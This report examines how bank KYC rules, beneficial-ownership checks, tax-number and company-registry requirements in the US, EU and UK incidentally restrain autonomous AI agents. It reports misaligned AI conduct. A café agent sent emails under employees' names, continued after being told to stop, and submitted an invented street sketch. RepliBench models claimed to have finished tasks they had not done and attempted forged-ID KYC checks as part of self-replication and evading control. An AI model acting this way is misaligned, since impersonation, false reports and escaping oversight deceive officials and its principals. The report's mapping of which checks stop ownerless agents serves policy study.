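# Identity Checks and Signature Requirements as Unplanned Controls on Autonomous AI Agents

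## Why rules written for people also restrain software

Banks, company registries, tax offices and notaries expect to deal with identified people. Before a bank opens an account or a registry enters a new company, someone has to give a name, show a document or sign. Legislators wrote these requirements to prevent fraud, money laundering and hasty promises, mostly before software could fill in a form unaided. The requirements now also slow or stop AI systems that act on their own, because these systems have no passport or date of birth and cannot sign by hand. An unplanned control is a rule or cost that exists for another reason but also restrains AI agents.

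Until recently, the people who ran these checks could assume they were dealing with a person. In *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, a talk prepared for Nordic merchants, David Birch (2026) recalls that merchants used to know a person had placed the order and only needed to find out whether the card belonged to that person. He then gives Meta's figures for its agent Muse, whose most common use so far has been shopping. Ten million people in the United States downloaded it in 40 days, and the average purchase was more than $200.

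### Agents, principals and persons

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, using tools, accounts and websites, with little supervision. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) contrasts agents with earlier generative models, which produced text or images but left the user to carry out any further steps. Users also now delegate more of the task. *AI Agents are not ready* gives the example of someone who asks an agent to book a flight home that lands before their daughter's recital, and to move a dentist's appointment if there is a conflict. The user states the goal, and the agent works out which websites to visit and what to book.

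The principal is the person or company for whom an agent acts and who answers for what the agent does. The terms "principal" and "agent" come from agency law, which long predates computers and assumes that both are persons. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) opens with the common-law definition, in which one person agrees that another person shall act for them, subject to their control. British law also requires the agent to have the legal capacity to act, so *AI and agency law* (2025), a note by the law firm Thomson Snell & Passmore, concludes that an AI system cannot be an agent in the legal sense. The everyday term "AI agent" therefore describes what the software does and gives it no legal standing.

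In law, a natural person is a human being, and a legal person is an entity, such as a company, that can own property, make contracts and sue. Software is neither. Minghui Xu (2026) points out in *The Agent Economy* that states recognise human beings through birth certificates, social security numbers and national identity systems, and that programs have no equivalent. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit observes in *Agentic AI Part II* that AI agents also cannot pay fines or damages or appear before a judge.

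The law has long recognized companies, which are also artificial, but a company is listed by name in a register and continues to exist over time. It is less clear what a register of AI agents would list. In *Beyond the Sum*, Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino (2025) expect systems that start and end thousands of agents per second, each an exact copy of another agent or a helper to one. Existing identity systems are built on the assumption that the holder of an identity will continue to exist.

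### Agents with a principal and agents without one

A delegated agent acts for a principal who has willingly given it access. Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI systems behave when they run real businesses, has set up some of the best-documented cases. Its founders signed the lease on a San Francisco storefront and then gave an agent named Luna its instructions, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. *On Running a Real Business*, a page written in Luna's voice, lists a bank account, procurement, email, a phone system and hiring among the things Luna controls. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna chose two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs. The company repeated the arrangement with a café in Stockholm and an agent named Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona negotiated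 with suppliers, hired two baristas and took in 44,000 kronor, about $4,659, in two weeks.

Neither agent needed a legal identity for this, because Andon Labs had one and it signed the leases and employed the staff. The law also tends to hold the principal to deals the agent makes. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) interprets a California statute to mean that an AI system's autonomy does not break the chain of accountability, and finds that general agency principles support the same conclusion.

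An agent without a principal is an AI agent that no person directs or answers for. Someone could build one to be independent, an owner could die, go bankrupt or forget a system that is still running, or an operator could lose control of one. Xu openly proposes building agents with identities "independent of any human operator" and their own crypto wallets. But Xu also writes that every action of today's agents ultimately depends on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys. If that is right, agents without a principal are for now mostly something to prepare for.

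Xu calls the identification requirements of banks and card networks insurmountable for autonomous agents. That is a fair description for an agent that acts for no one, at least where the checks work as intended, but it is wrong for a delegated agent, whose principal shows a passport once and hands over the login. The same rule can therefore stop one program and only briefly inconvenience the owner of another, though the two programs may be identical. Most of what follows depends on this distinction.

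The person who passes an identity check may not be the only one directing the agent, and a bank that has identified the user has learned nothing about any others. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer who, through instructions the user never sees, configures a shopping agent to favour retailers that share revenue. Christina Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that existing agency law has no adequate tools for such hidden parties.

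### Three things a check can establish

Whoever runs a check may want to know any of three things:

1. Is there a real, identifiable person?
2. Does that person answer for what follows?
3. Did that person intend this act?

A passport helps answer the first question. Naming a director or an account holder helps answer the second, since it gives a creditor or a prosecutor someone to pursue. A signature mainly helps answer the third, though lawyers say it has other purposes too.

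Online services usually require less proof. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino divide digital security into authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and authorisation, which determines what that party may do. A correct password shows that the person or program making the request knows it, but not that a human is at the keyboard or meant to place this particular order. The same paper notes that services verify an identity carefully at the start and then rely on stored proof of that check. An agent that begins work after its principal has logged in may therefore never have to pass the initial check.

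The Stockholm café shows that the three questions can have different answers. Mona placed ten separate orders with one supplier of disposables within 48 hours, wasting $106 in delivery fees. The supplier had an identifiable customer, and that customer bore the cost, but no human had intended ten deliveries. Mona also emailed the city's alcohol licensing department under the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human name faster. After being told to stop, it did the same under another colleague's name. Each time, the officials saw the name of a real person who had not written the message, so a name alone is poor evidence on any of the three questions.

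### The checks that a small online shop meets

Suppose someone tells an AI agent to start a small online shop. The first two steps below come from Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino's account of an imagined founder, Sam, launching a software business. The rest are typical of a small company.

1. **A domain name.** The registrar asks for an email address, a password, contact details, a payment card and a code that it sends to a phone.
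2. **Hosting and shop software.** The provider asks for another account, business details and a means of payment. Many sites also put a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be hard for software, in front of the sign-up form.
3. **A company.** If the shop is to be a legal person in its own right, the registry asks who is forming it and, in many places, who will run it.
4. **A tax number.** The tax office may ask for a human being whom it can hold responsible.
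5. **A bank account.** The bank has to establish who the customer is and, for a company, often who stands behind it.
6. **Card payments.** Card networks require a business to have a legal registration and a tax number, as Xu notes, so this step depends on earlier ones.
7. **Contracts.** Suppliers and landlords ask for a signature, and a few kinds of document need a witness or a notary.

The order varies, and a person who trades in their own name can skip the third step. When an agent works for a principal, the agent does most of the typing, and the principal supplies the card, reads out the code and signs. An agent without a principal will probably get stuck well before it reaches the bank. The registrar in the first step makes no serious attempt to identify anyone, but it requires a card, which can normally be traced to an account holder whom a bank has already identified. Many of the steps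 rely on a bank's identity check in this way.

The CAPTCHA is the only one of these obstacles meant to keep software out, since nobody designed the tax form or the bank's passport check with bots in mind. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, who want agents to become full participants in markets, accept that anti-bot measures were once necessary but object that they now block legitimate agents too.

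### Surden's theory of latent constraints

A restraint that nobody enacted can still regulate conduct as a law does. In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, Harry Surden (2007) explains how this happens and why it tends to end badly. Surden builds on Lawrence Lessig's observation that four things regulate conduct: law, markets, social norms, and the physical and technical state of the world, which Surden calls structure. All four work by making some conduct harder or less appealing. A structural constraint is explicit if somebody put it there on purpose, as with a fence or an encryption scheme, and latent if it is a by-product of how the world is.

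One of Surden's examples is paper court records, which were public and in some cases contained social security numbers and financial details. To find them, a stranger had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for large physical files and read through possibly thousands of pages. No rule forbade the search, but the labour involved protected people's privacy well enough that nobody needed one, until courts removed that labour by putting searchable records on public websites.

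Legislators tend to overlook this kind of protection because, unlike a statute, a practical obstacle draws little attention. As long as the unwanted conduct stays rare, few people ask why. Surden infers that the absence of a law may show only that nobody had yet needed to decide whether to protect an interest, not that society decided to leave it unprotected.

The mechanism of restraint differs too. A driver can break a speed limit and risk the fine, but cannot exceed a maximum speed built into the car, assuming that the limiter holds. Surden, following the economist Gary Becker, writes the deterrent force of a law as an expected cost:

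expected cost = probability of detection × probability of conviction × penalty

For an agent without a principal, the last term in this formula is zero or close to it, because there is nobody to fine or imprison. The threat of later punishment therefore does little, and control depends almost entirely on barriers that work in advance. For a delegated agent, the penalty falls on the principal, so deterrence works as usual.

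Barriers of this sort tend to work almost completely or hardly at all, so the protection can disappear suddenly when a new technology removes the difficulty behind it. Surden gives the example of radio tags on consumer goods, which could let a stranger with a reader several feet away learn what is in a closed briefcase. Something similar had already happened to copyright, which had relied in part on the expense of copying. After photocopiers and the internet removed that expense, publishers deliberately tried to rebuild the barrier with technical locks.

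Identity checks differ from these examples in that the duty to identify a bank customer is a law that regulators enforce. Only its effect on software is latent. That effect can weaken in two ways. Technology can make the requirement easier to satisfy, as it did with court records, or the authority in charge can relax the requirement for sensible reasons, such as sparing small firms a trip to an office. In the second case, the rule may still serve its official purpose but no longer restrain AI agents.

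Mona, the café's AI agent, applied for an outdoor seating permit through a police website that did not require BankID, Sweden's electronic identification, according to Andon Labs' own account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Presumably the website's designers saw little danger in a false request for café tables. Mona included a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision. A person reading the drawing caught the problem, but this took up police time, which is Willison's complaint about the experiment.

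Surden would have legislators look for such dependencies before the technology spreads. They should work out which obstacle it weakens, what unwanted conduct that obstacle has been limiting, and what else could limit that conduct without hindering harmless uses. The last step is needed because latent constraints don't distinguish harmless uses from harmful ones. An identity check hinders an honest shopkeeper's agent as well as one that nobody controls, and copying the old obstacle into a new law would preserve that fault.

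No one in particular is responsible for preserving the restraint that identity checks happen to place on software. A bank supervisor judges identification rules by their effect on fraud and money laundering, and a company registry has its own reasons for making a filing easier or harder. Either could remove the restraint without noticing.

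## How banks identify a customer, and how AI models have fared

Failing a bank's identity check affects most of the other steps in opening an online shop, because they rely on it. Banks call this check know-your-customer (KYC), the duty to establish who a customer is before and during the relationship.

In the United States, banks' duty to identify customers comes from a statute and two regulations, one on customers themselves and one on the people who own or control corporate customers. Some of the requirements call for a human being, but others call only for information, which software can supply as easily as a person can.

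### Four pieces of data

Section 326 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed in October 2001, directs the Treasury to set minimum standards for identifying anyone who opens an account. Under the text published on govinfo, the US government's online source for its laws, banks must verify the person's identity "to the extent reasonable and practicable", keep records of the information they used, and consult government lists of known or suspected terrorists. The Treasury must also consider the various ways people open accounts, so the statute leaves room for opening one without visiting a branch.

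The resulting regulation is the customer identification rule, 31 CFR 1020.220. Its current text is in the eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations. Before opening an account, a bank must obtain four things:

1. **A name.**
2. **A date of birth**, if the customer is an individual.
3. **An address.** For an individual this is normally a street address, and for a company it is a place of business or other physical location.
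4. **An identification number.** For a US person or company this is a taxpayer identification number. A foreign individual may instead give a passport number or the number of a similar government document.

An AI agent without a principal cannot truthfully complete this form because it has no date of birth or government-issued identification number. A delegated agent can enter its principal's details, since the rule requires the bank to hold the customer's details but does not require the customer to type them in personally.

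The rule also lets a bank open an account for a customer who has applied for a tax number but not yet received it, if the bank confirms the application and collects the number within a reasonable time. For credit cards, the bank may get the data from a third party instead of from the customer.

### What counts as knowing a customer

After collecting the data, the bank has to verify it. Its procedures must allow it to form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer", which is a lower standard than certainty. Each bank decides how to meet that standard based on its size, location, customers and types of account, so two banks can lawfully ask the same applicant for different proof. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the anti-money-laundering rules, has published guidance from the banking agencies. *Interagency Interpretive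 Guidance Customer Identification* treats the four pieces of data as a minimum, which banks should supplement according to risk.

A bank may verify a person's identity with documents, typically an unexpired driver's licence or passport with a photograph. It may also verify identity without them, for example by contacting the customer, checking their details against a credit bureau or public database, or asking another bank for a reference. Banks that open accounts remotely need procedures for verifying those customers.

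The rule doesn't mention selfies or live video. A bank that asks for a selfie does so under its own procedures, as one way of forming a reasonable belief about who the applicant is. This matters for AI agents because a live image is the part of the process that comes closest to showing that a human is present, and a bank could replace it with a database comparison and still comply.

A bank can also verify a customer after opening the account, as long as it does so within a reasonable time. Each bank has to decide in advance what a customer may do with the account in the meantime, when to refuse or close an account, and when to file a suspicious activity report, a confidential notice to the government. One successful identification can serve several firms, because the rule also lets a bank rely on another regulated institution's check if that institution certifies every year that it is carrying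 out the agreed procedures.

### The people behind a company

The customer identification rule requires much less information about people when the customer is a company. The company gives its name, place of business and tax number, and the bank can verify these with documents such as articles of incorporation or a business licence. The bank has to look into the individuals who control the account only if it judges the account risky enough to warrant this and cannot verify the company in any other way.

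Until a decade ago, federal rules did not generally require banks to identify a company's beneficial owners, the natural persons who ultimately own or control it. FinCEN explained in *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) that this gap let "criminals, kleptocrats, and others looking to hide ill-gotten proceeds" use the financial system anonymously. It closed the gap with a due diligence rule, 31 CFR 1010.230, which requires banks to identify those owners. The rule was aimed at shell companies, but as a side effect it is also the most direct obstacle to opening a bank account for a company run entirely by software.

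The eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* sets two tests:

- **Ownership.** The bank must identify each individual who directly or indirectly owns 25 per cent or more of the company. If a trust holds such a stake, the trustee counts as the owner.
- **Control.** The bank must identify one individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct the company, such as a chief executive or treasurer.

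At most four people can pass the ownership test, which requires a stake of at least 25 per cent, and sometimes nobody does. If ten shareholders each hold a tenth of a company, none of them passes, but the bank must still name one person under the control test. Every company that the rule covers therefore has between one and five beneficial owners, according to the FFIEC's manual for bank examiners, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*.

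The control test is harder for an AI agent to satisfy. Luna, the agent that runs the San Francisco shop, makes many of the decisions a manager would, but a bank's form would have to name one of the humans at Andon Labs instead. The rule has no alternative for a company that no human directs.

The bank verifies a named owner's identity much as it would any individual customer's, though it may accept a photocopy of the document. It doesn't have to verify that the person really owns or controls the company. The individual who opens the account certifies the ownership information to the best of their knowledge, and the bank may rely on that certification unless it knows of facts that reasonably cast doubt on it. A bank can therefore confirm that a named director exists and still be wrong about whether that person runs the company. *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* (Sanneh,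 2026) notes that the administration has ended most reporting of company owners to the government, so the bank also has less to compare the certification with than it might once have had.

The rule does not cover some customers, including regulated banks, state-regulated insurers and companies that file reports with the US securities regulator. It also exempts certain kinds of credit, such as loans to buy postage or lease equipment, but those two exemptions do not cover accounts that can pay third parties or receive money from them. FinCEN was presumably concerned about money laundering, but an AI agent would need the same kind of account to hire help or rent computers.

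The table sets out, for each step, whether the law calls for a natural person or only for data.

| Step | What the bank relies on | Does it take a natural person? |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting an individual's details | Name, date of birth, address, number | The details must belong to one, but software can enter them |
| Verifying an individual | A photo document, or a match with outside records | The document or records must concern one; the rule does not require a live appearance |
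| Collecting and verifying a company's details | Name, place of business, tax number, proof that the company exists | No |
| Certifying a company's owners | A statement by the individual opening the account | Yes, to make the statement |
| Ownership test | Anyone with 25 per cent or more | Only if someone owns that much |
| Control test | One individual who runs the company | Yes, in every case |
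| Screening against terrorist lists | The customer's name | No |

Only the certification requires a human being to do something. The other rules require at most that a human being exist and that the bank have the right information about them. Of the three questions in the previous section, the rules are fairly strong on whether there is a real person. They are weaker on whether that person is responsible for the account, and they barely address whether the person intended a particular payment.

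### After the account opens

After identifying a customer, a bank must understand the nature and purpose of the relationship well enough to build a risk profile of the customer, under a rule included in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer identification programs for banks, savings associations, credit unions* (2018). The bank must then monitor the account for suspicious transactions, report them, and update its information about the customer, including a company's beneficial owners, as the risk requires.

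Banks monitor how money moves, regardless of who is at the keyboard, so monitoring is the one part of the process that still applies to a delegated agent after the principal has handed over the login. An agent that makes hundreds of small payments overnight may not fit the account holder's profile, and the bank may ask questions. But banks use these profiles to catch crime. An agent that buys too many disposable cups, as Mona did in Stockholm, would look to a bank like a careless café owner, and an agent without a principal might go unnoticed for a long time if it spent money in ordinary ways.

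Banks need to monitor even customers whose identity is genuine, because identity guarantees little about conduct. The White House's *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (2026), an executive order signed in May, cites an analysis of Chinese money laundering networks in which foreign passport holders used US accounts to help launder more than $312 billion. A bank can use a passport to identify whom to pursue, which deters some people but not others. If an AI agent has no principal, there is no one to pursue, so the bank can only refuse the account or notice suspicious transactions.

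### What changed in 2026

US regulators reopened the due diligence rule in 2026, mainly to reduce banks' costs and to carry out immigration policy. As of July, the customer identification rule had not changed since its September 2020 amendment.

In February, FinCEN issued an order relaxing the due diligence rule. Banks previously had to identify a company's beneficial owners each time the company opened another account. They now have to do so only when the company opens its first account with them, when they learn facts that cast doubt on what they were told, or when their own risk procedures call for it. The change spares honest businesses some repetitive paperwork, but it also means that a company whose accounts are run by an AI agent will less often have to involve a human after the first account. Surden expected legislators to overlook this kind of loss.

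In April, FinCEN proposed a broader reform of anti-money-laundering programmes. According to a summary by the law firm Venable, *Federal Regulators Propose Major Reforms to AML Requirements* (2026), the proposal would make customer due diligence part of a bank's internal controls rather than a separate pillar of the programme. This would not by itself change whom a bank has to identify. A June proposal, FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), would extend customer identification requirements to companies that issue stablecoins, which are crypto tokens meant to match the value of a currency.

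The May executive order pushed towards stricter checks. It told the Treasury to propose stronger due diligence rules within 90 days, and told the Treasury and the banking regulators to consider changes to customer identification within 180 days, with particular attention to identity cards that foreign consulates issue. FinCEN published its due diligence proposal on 17 November. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists three changes:

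- The February relief would become a permanent part of the rule.
- The rule would confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justify it.
- Banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number when identifying a beneficial owner.

The FDIC (2026), which supervises many US banks and insures their deposits, welcomed the proposal. Its chairman, Travis Hill, said more flexibility would let banks focus on the greatest threats. WilmerHale calls the first change welcome and the other two more politically controversial. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

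The proposed restriction on tax numbers would make little difference to AI agents. The IRS issues individual taxpayer identification numbers to people who cannot get a Social Security number, so both kinds of number belong to people. The proposal would limit which people can be named on the form, but the form would still have to name a person.

A larger change could come with less notice, because the customer identification rule lets a banking regulator exempt any bank or type of account by order if the Treasury agrees. The regulator and the Treasury must consider whether the exemption is consistent with the purposes of the anti-money-laundering law and with sound banking. They may consider other appropriate factors, but they don't have to consider how the exemption would change the rule's effect on software.

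### The European rules from July 2027

The European Union has so far relied mostly on directives, which each member state turns into its own law. From 10 July 2027, Regulation (EU) 2024/1624 will apply directly to banks and other covered firms across the Union. It requires more data about an individual than the US rule does, including place of birth and nationality.

The European rules also allow a narrower range of verification methods. A European bank will have to use an identity document or an electronic identification that meets EU standards, along with other reliable sources where necessary, whereas a US bank may decide that a comparison with outside records is enough. The European approach ties the check more closely to something a state has issued or recognised, which should make it harder for an agent without a principal to pass.

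For companies, the regulation uses a general ownership threshold of 25 per cent, as the US does, and also covers people who control a company by other means. Banks in both places are supposed to obtain the name of at least one human. US banks must always name someone in charge of the company, while European banks must identify its senior managers only if they can find no beneficial owner.

### The RepliBench test

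The law describes what a bank should require, but a requirement stops software only if the software can't produce a convincing answer. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, measured whether AI models could do so as part of a study of self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers without human help. A self-replicating system would be an agent without a principal, and would need money or computing power to keep running.

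AISI's *RepliBench* breaks self-replication into four capabilities: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running while avoiding human control. The researchers divided each capability into testable skills by adapting fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to trace how a system could fail. This produced 20 families of tasks, many with easier and harder variants. The models worked in a closed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

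In one family of tasks, the model had to pass a simple simulated KYC check by producing a selfie and a matching picture of a made-up identity document. Another required the model to sign up for an account with Amazon's cloud service, including simulated confirmation by email and text message. Others involved creating a bitcoin wallet and sending a payment.

AISI tested seven leading models and scored them by pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds on 7 per cent of independent attempts would score just over 50 per cent. The best model scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when AISI counted only the hardest variants.

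The models generally did better on checks that required data than on checks that required a person. They were good at navigating cloud providers' websites, renting suitable machines and handling crypto transactions, and they had some success in persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed the KYC check completely. AISI concluded that the models would face "significant barriers accessing traditional financial systems without human enablers", which leaves open the possibility that people would help them.

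Some of the failures in the study may reflect reluctance more than inability. The researchers saw models claim to have finished tasks they had not attempted, refuse after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skip steps that seemed ethically dubious, and forging an identity document could well be one such step. But AISI also describes models that tried and produced crude, overly simple cards, so poor image-making probably explains much of the result.

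The simulated check also covered only part of what a US bank does. A real bank needs an address and a tax number, may compare them with outside records, and monitors the account afterwards. Passing the test would therefore not have shown that a model could open and keep a bank account. Failing it was more informative, because a model that cannot pass a simple version of a check is unlikely to pass a stricter one. AISI intended the benchmark to be read this way. If models cannot do the component tasks, they probably cannot replicate, but success at every task would not prove that they can.

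Image generation had already improved between the tests and their publication, and the researchers wrote that they "expect the performance on the KYC check evaluation to substantially improve".

### Later results and forged documents

Overall scores on the benchmark rose quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, follows 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 per cent. The report also gives the highest score in each area in the third quarter of 2025:

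| Area | Highest score |
|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | 80% |
| Obtaining computing power | 84% |
| Copying itself onto new machines | 46% |
| Keeping the copy running | 70% |

These figures combine several tasks, so we can't infer from a score of 84 per cent for obtaining computing power how the same model would do at an identity check. The steps most like ordinary online shopping had become the easiest. AISI cautions that the tasks are simplified versions of real ones, and that real replication would require completing many of them in sequence without being noticed. In 2025 it judged that models were unlikely to manage this outside controlled conditions. Models have improved a great deal since, and the complete failure at the KYC check is now best treated as a baseline for later tests.

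Banks' reports support the researchers' forecast about images. In November 2024, FinCEN issued an alert on deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or audio made with AI. Since 2023, it had received more reports from financial institutions about suspected deepfakes, often involving altered or invented identity documents. In some cases, criminals had opened accounts with false identities, apparently made with generative AI, and used them to launder money from other frauds.

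The schemes in FinCEN's alert show that some banks had accepted AI-made identities before AISI's test models failed to produce a passable one. People ran those schemes, so the alert is not evidence of an AI agent opening an account for itself. AISI's models probably failed more because of the quality of the pictures they could make than because of anything in the law.

A convincing generated image may satisfy a step that compares a face with a document, but it does not create a tax record or a credit history. Banks that rely mainly on photographs are therefore more vulnerable to image generation than banks that also consult independent records. Stolen personal data can weaken checks against those records too, though it belongs to a real person who may eventually complain. The "reasonable belief" standard gives a bank a reason to change its methods as forgeries improve, because a belief about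 a customer's identity is less reasonable when it rests on a picture anyone can generate.

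## Registering a company and getting a tax number

A bank that accepts a company's articles of incorporation and tax number relies on whatever checks the issuing offices made. In the United States, a state registers the company and the federal tax office issues the number. The state may learn almost nothing about the people involved, but the tax office requires the name of a human being. For a little over a year, the Treasury also required most companies to report their owners, but it has permanently dropped that requirement. By contrast, the United Kingdom has required individuals to prove their identity before becoming company directors since November 2025.

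### What Ohio asks for

Each US state has its own company law and register. Ohio is a useful example because ClawBank, a project that builds financial services for AI agents, says its agent Manfred formed a company there in May 2026.

Small American businesses usually take the form of a limited liability company (LLC), which shields its owners from most of the company's debts. To create one in Ohio, one or more persons sign articles of organization and deliver them to the secretary of state. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.16 Articles of organization* (2021) requires the articles to give the company's name and the name and street address of a statutory agent, a person or firm that receives lawsuits and official notices for the company. The agent must accept the appointment in writing.

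The LLC normally exists as soon as the secretary of state files the articles, which do not have to name its owners or managers. At any time afterwards, the owners can write the operating agreement, which sets out how they will run the company.

An older version of Ohio's form, the Secretary of State's *Articles of Organization for a Domestic Limited Liability Company* (2014), collected little information about the signer. Any member, manager or other representative could sign, and by signing certified that they had the authority to do so. The form had no space for a date of birth or passport number, and the office refused any filing that contained a Social Security or tax number, presumably because filings are public. Refusing these numbers protected founders from the kind of exposure Surden described with court records, but it left the registry with no number to check a name against.

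Filing articles of organization in Ohio costs $99, online or by mail, and the state requires no annual report, according to BizReport's *How To File The Articles Of Organization In Ohio* (2026). Under the older form, an LLC also lasted indefinitely unless its founders chose an end date. So if an owner dies or forgets about a company that an AI agent is still running, the company may stay on the register for years before anyone at the registry has reason to ask about it.

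Criminals have already exploited weak registry records to open bank accounts. Pape (2026), in *How a fraud ring weaponized New Jersey business filings*, reports that eight people pleaded guilty in an $11 million scheme. The group changed or invented business registry records, then opened accounts at about 30 institutions in the names of businesses that were owed payments.

### The responsible party

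A company needs an employer identification number (EIN), a nine-digit federal tax number, even for many purposes unrelated to employees. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issues EINs and requires each applicant to name a responsible party, someone who owns or effectively controls the entity and directly or indirectly manages its funds and assets. The responsible party is usually the principal officer in a corporation and a general partner in a partnership.

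The IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* states that the responsible party on a tax number application must be a person, unless the applicant is a government body. The application must include that person's Social Security number or individual taxpayer identification number.

Companies could once be responsible parties themselves. In March 2019, the IRS (2019) announced that from 13 May only individuals with taxpayer numbers could fill this role, which stopped entities from using their own EINs to obtain more. The IRS made the change as part of a security review. It did not mention AI, but said that naming an individual would make the process more secure and transparent.

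The change still matters for AI agents because, under the old practice, a company with one EIN could obtain numbers for further companies without naming a human each time. An agent with access to the first company's records could have done the paperwork. Each new company now has to name an individual, although the same individual can presumably appear on many applications.

The individual named as the responsible party must also have authority over the company's property. A child who is entitled to the property but has no authority to direct it does not qualify. Neither does a nominee, whom the IRS describes as someone with limited authority to act during the company's formation and little or no control over its assets. A nominee may handle the state filing, but the company must identify its responsible party before it applies for an EIN. If an agent without a principal ran a company, nobody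 could truthfully fill in this part of the form.

The rule still depends on honest answers. Tax professionals may complete the application for a client, so the responsible party does not have to. A company must report a new responsible party within 60 days, but the IRS relies on the company to send the form. If the responsible party dies and an AI agent keeps the company running, the IRS could go on listing the dead person until somebody corrects the record.

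### The end of ownership reporting

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act on 1 January 2021 to give the government a record of who owns American companies. FinCEN's reporting rule took effect three years later and covered about 32 million companies, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. Lawsuits and injunctions soon interrupted it. In March 2025 the Treasury suspended enforcement against US citizens and domestic companies, then exempted domestic companies from the rule. This left about 20,000 foreign companies subject to the rule, fewer than one in a thousand of the original number.

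FinCEN announced a final rule on 11 August 2026 that made the exemption permanent, and the rule took effect three days later. Companies formed in the United States do not have to report anything. Companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state must still report their foreign owners, but not their American ones.

FinCEN will also delete information already reported about Americans. It plans to search its database once for information that it reasonably believes concerns a US person, for example because a record includes a US passport or driver's licence. The search will not cover information that arrives after 10 February 2027.

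The deletion also covers company applicants, the individuals who filed a company's registration papers or directed someone else to file them. This may be the more significant loss where AI agents are concerned, because an applicant's name shows who set up the company rather than who stands to gain from it. Ohio's articles may not identify either person.

The Treasury said it ended the reporting requirements because they burdened small businesses. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Secretary Scott Bessent called the rule a victory for common sense and said it removed a burdensome requirement "without compromising our national security". The law let the Treasury exempt companies whose reports would not serve the public interest and would not be highly useful against money laundering and other serious crimes.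 Neither the release nor the summary by Bisanz and colleagues mentions AI.

Ownership reporting would not have kept an agent from forming a company, because a company reported its owners to a different office from the one that registered it. But it would have given investigators a name to start from if the company later caused harm. The final rule leaves banks' ownership checks in place, and Bisanz and colleagues note that FinCEN reaffirmed the importance of those checks. For a company formed in Ohio, the main federal requirements to name a human are now in the tax application and the bank's form.

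### Identity verification in the United Kingdom

For many years Companies House, the UK's company registrar, could not verify the information it received. *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026), by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, reports that the register has listed directors called Jesus Christ and Darth Vader. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave the registrar new powers, and identity verification became compulsory on 18 November 2025.

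The duty covers directors and people with significant control, the British term for those who own or control a company under the relevant tests. It also covers equivalent roles, such as members of a limited liability partnership. The Companies House (2025) enforcement policy describes two steps:

1. **The check.** The individual proves their identity through GOV.UK One Login, the government's sign-in service, or through an authorised provider such as an accountant. They then receive a unique personal code.
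2. **The statement.** Companies House receives a statement that the person's identity is verified, together with the code. A person who holds several positions uses the same code for each.

The deadline for verifying identity depends on the person's role. A new company cannot register until its directors have verified their identities, and an existing company cannot appoint a director who has not done so. New controlling persons have 14 days to verify. Existing directors had to verify by the time their company filed its next annual confirmation statement, which confirms that its details are up to date, so their deadlines fell between November 2025 and November 2026.

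An agent without a principal cannot become a new director, because it has no identity to verify and therefore no code to put on the application. For existing directors, Companies House relies more on the threat of punishment, which can deter a principal but not an agent without one.

Like other stored proofs of identity, the personal code does not prove that the person who passed the check is the one now filing the document or running the company. Once its principal has verified their identity, a delegated agent could prepare the company's later filings. People who only file documents do not yet have to verify their identity, because the government has delayed that part of the reform.

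*Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) reports that 88.1 per cent of companies had met the requirements linked to their confirmation statement by 11 November 2026. Another 11.4 per cent were on a route towards compliance or enforcement. The registrar had verified 12.18 million appointments, but fewer people, since one person can hold several appointments.

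Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports more than 75,000 corrections to personal data following verification, and 14,000 inaccurate addresses found for controlling persons. These figures show that the register has become more accurate, but they do not measure how many false directors the check has kept out.

The stated reasons were to make the register more reliable and to stop criminals from misusing companies. Companies House also expects better information to help legitimate businesses. AI does not appear in its account or in the American ones.

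### The first fines and the critics

On 16 September 2026, the Insolvency Service, the government agency that investigates misconduct by company directors, won its first convictions for failing to verify identities. Its *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) reports the convictions of three directors at two companies. The court fined them £80, £166 and £307, and with costs and surcharges they paid between £197 and £515 each. The convictions also covered their companies' late confirmation statements.

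The largest fine went to a director who had verified his own identity but, although he knew the law, had not taken reasonable steps to stop an unverified colleague from acting as a director. British directors therefore have some duty to police one another. The Insolvency Service describes that duty in terms of unverified individuals, so it may not apply to a director who leaves directors' decisions to software.

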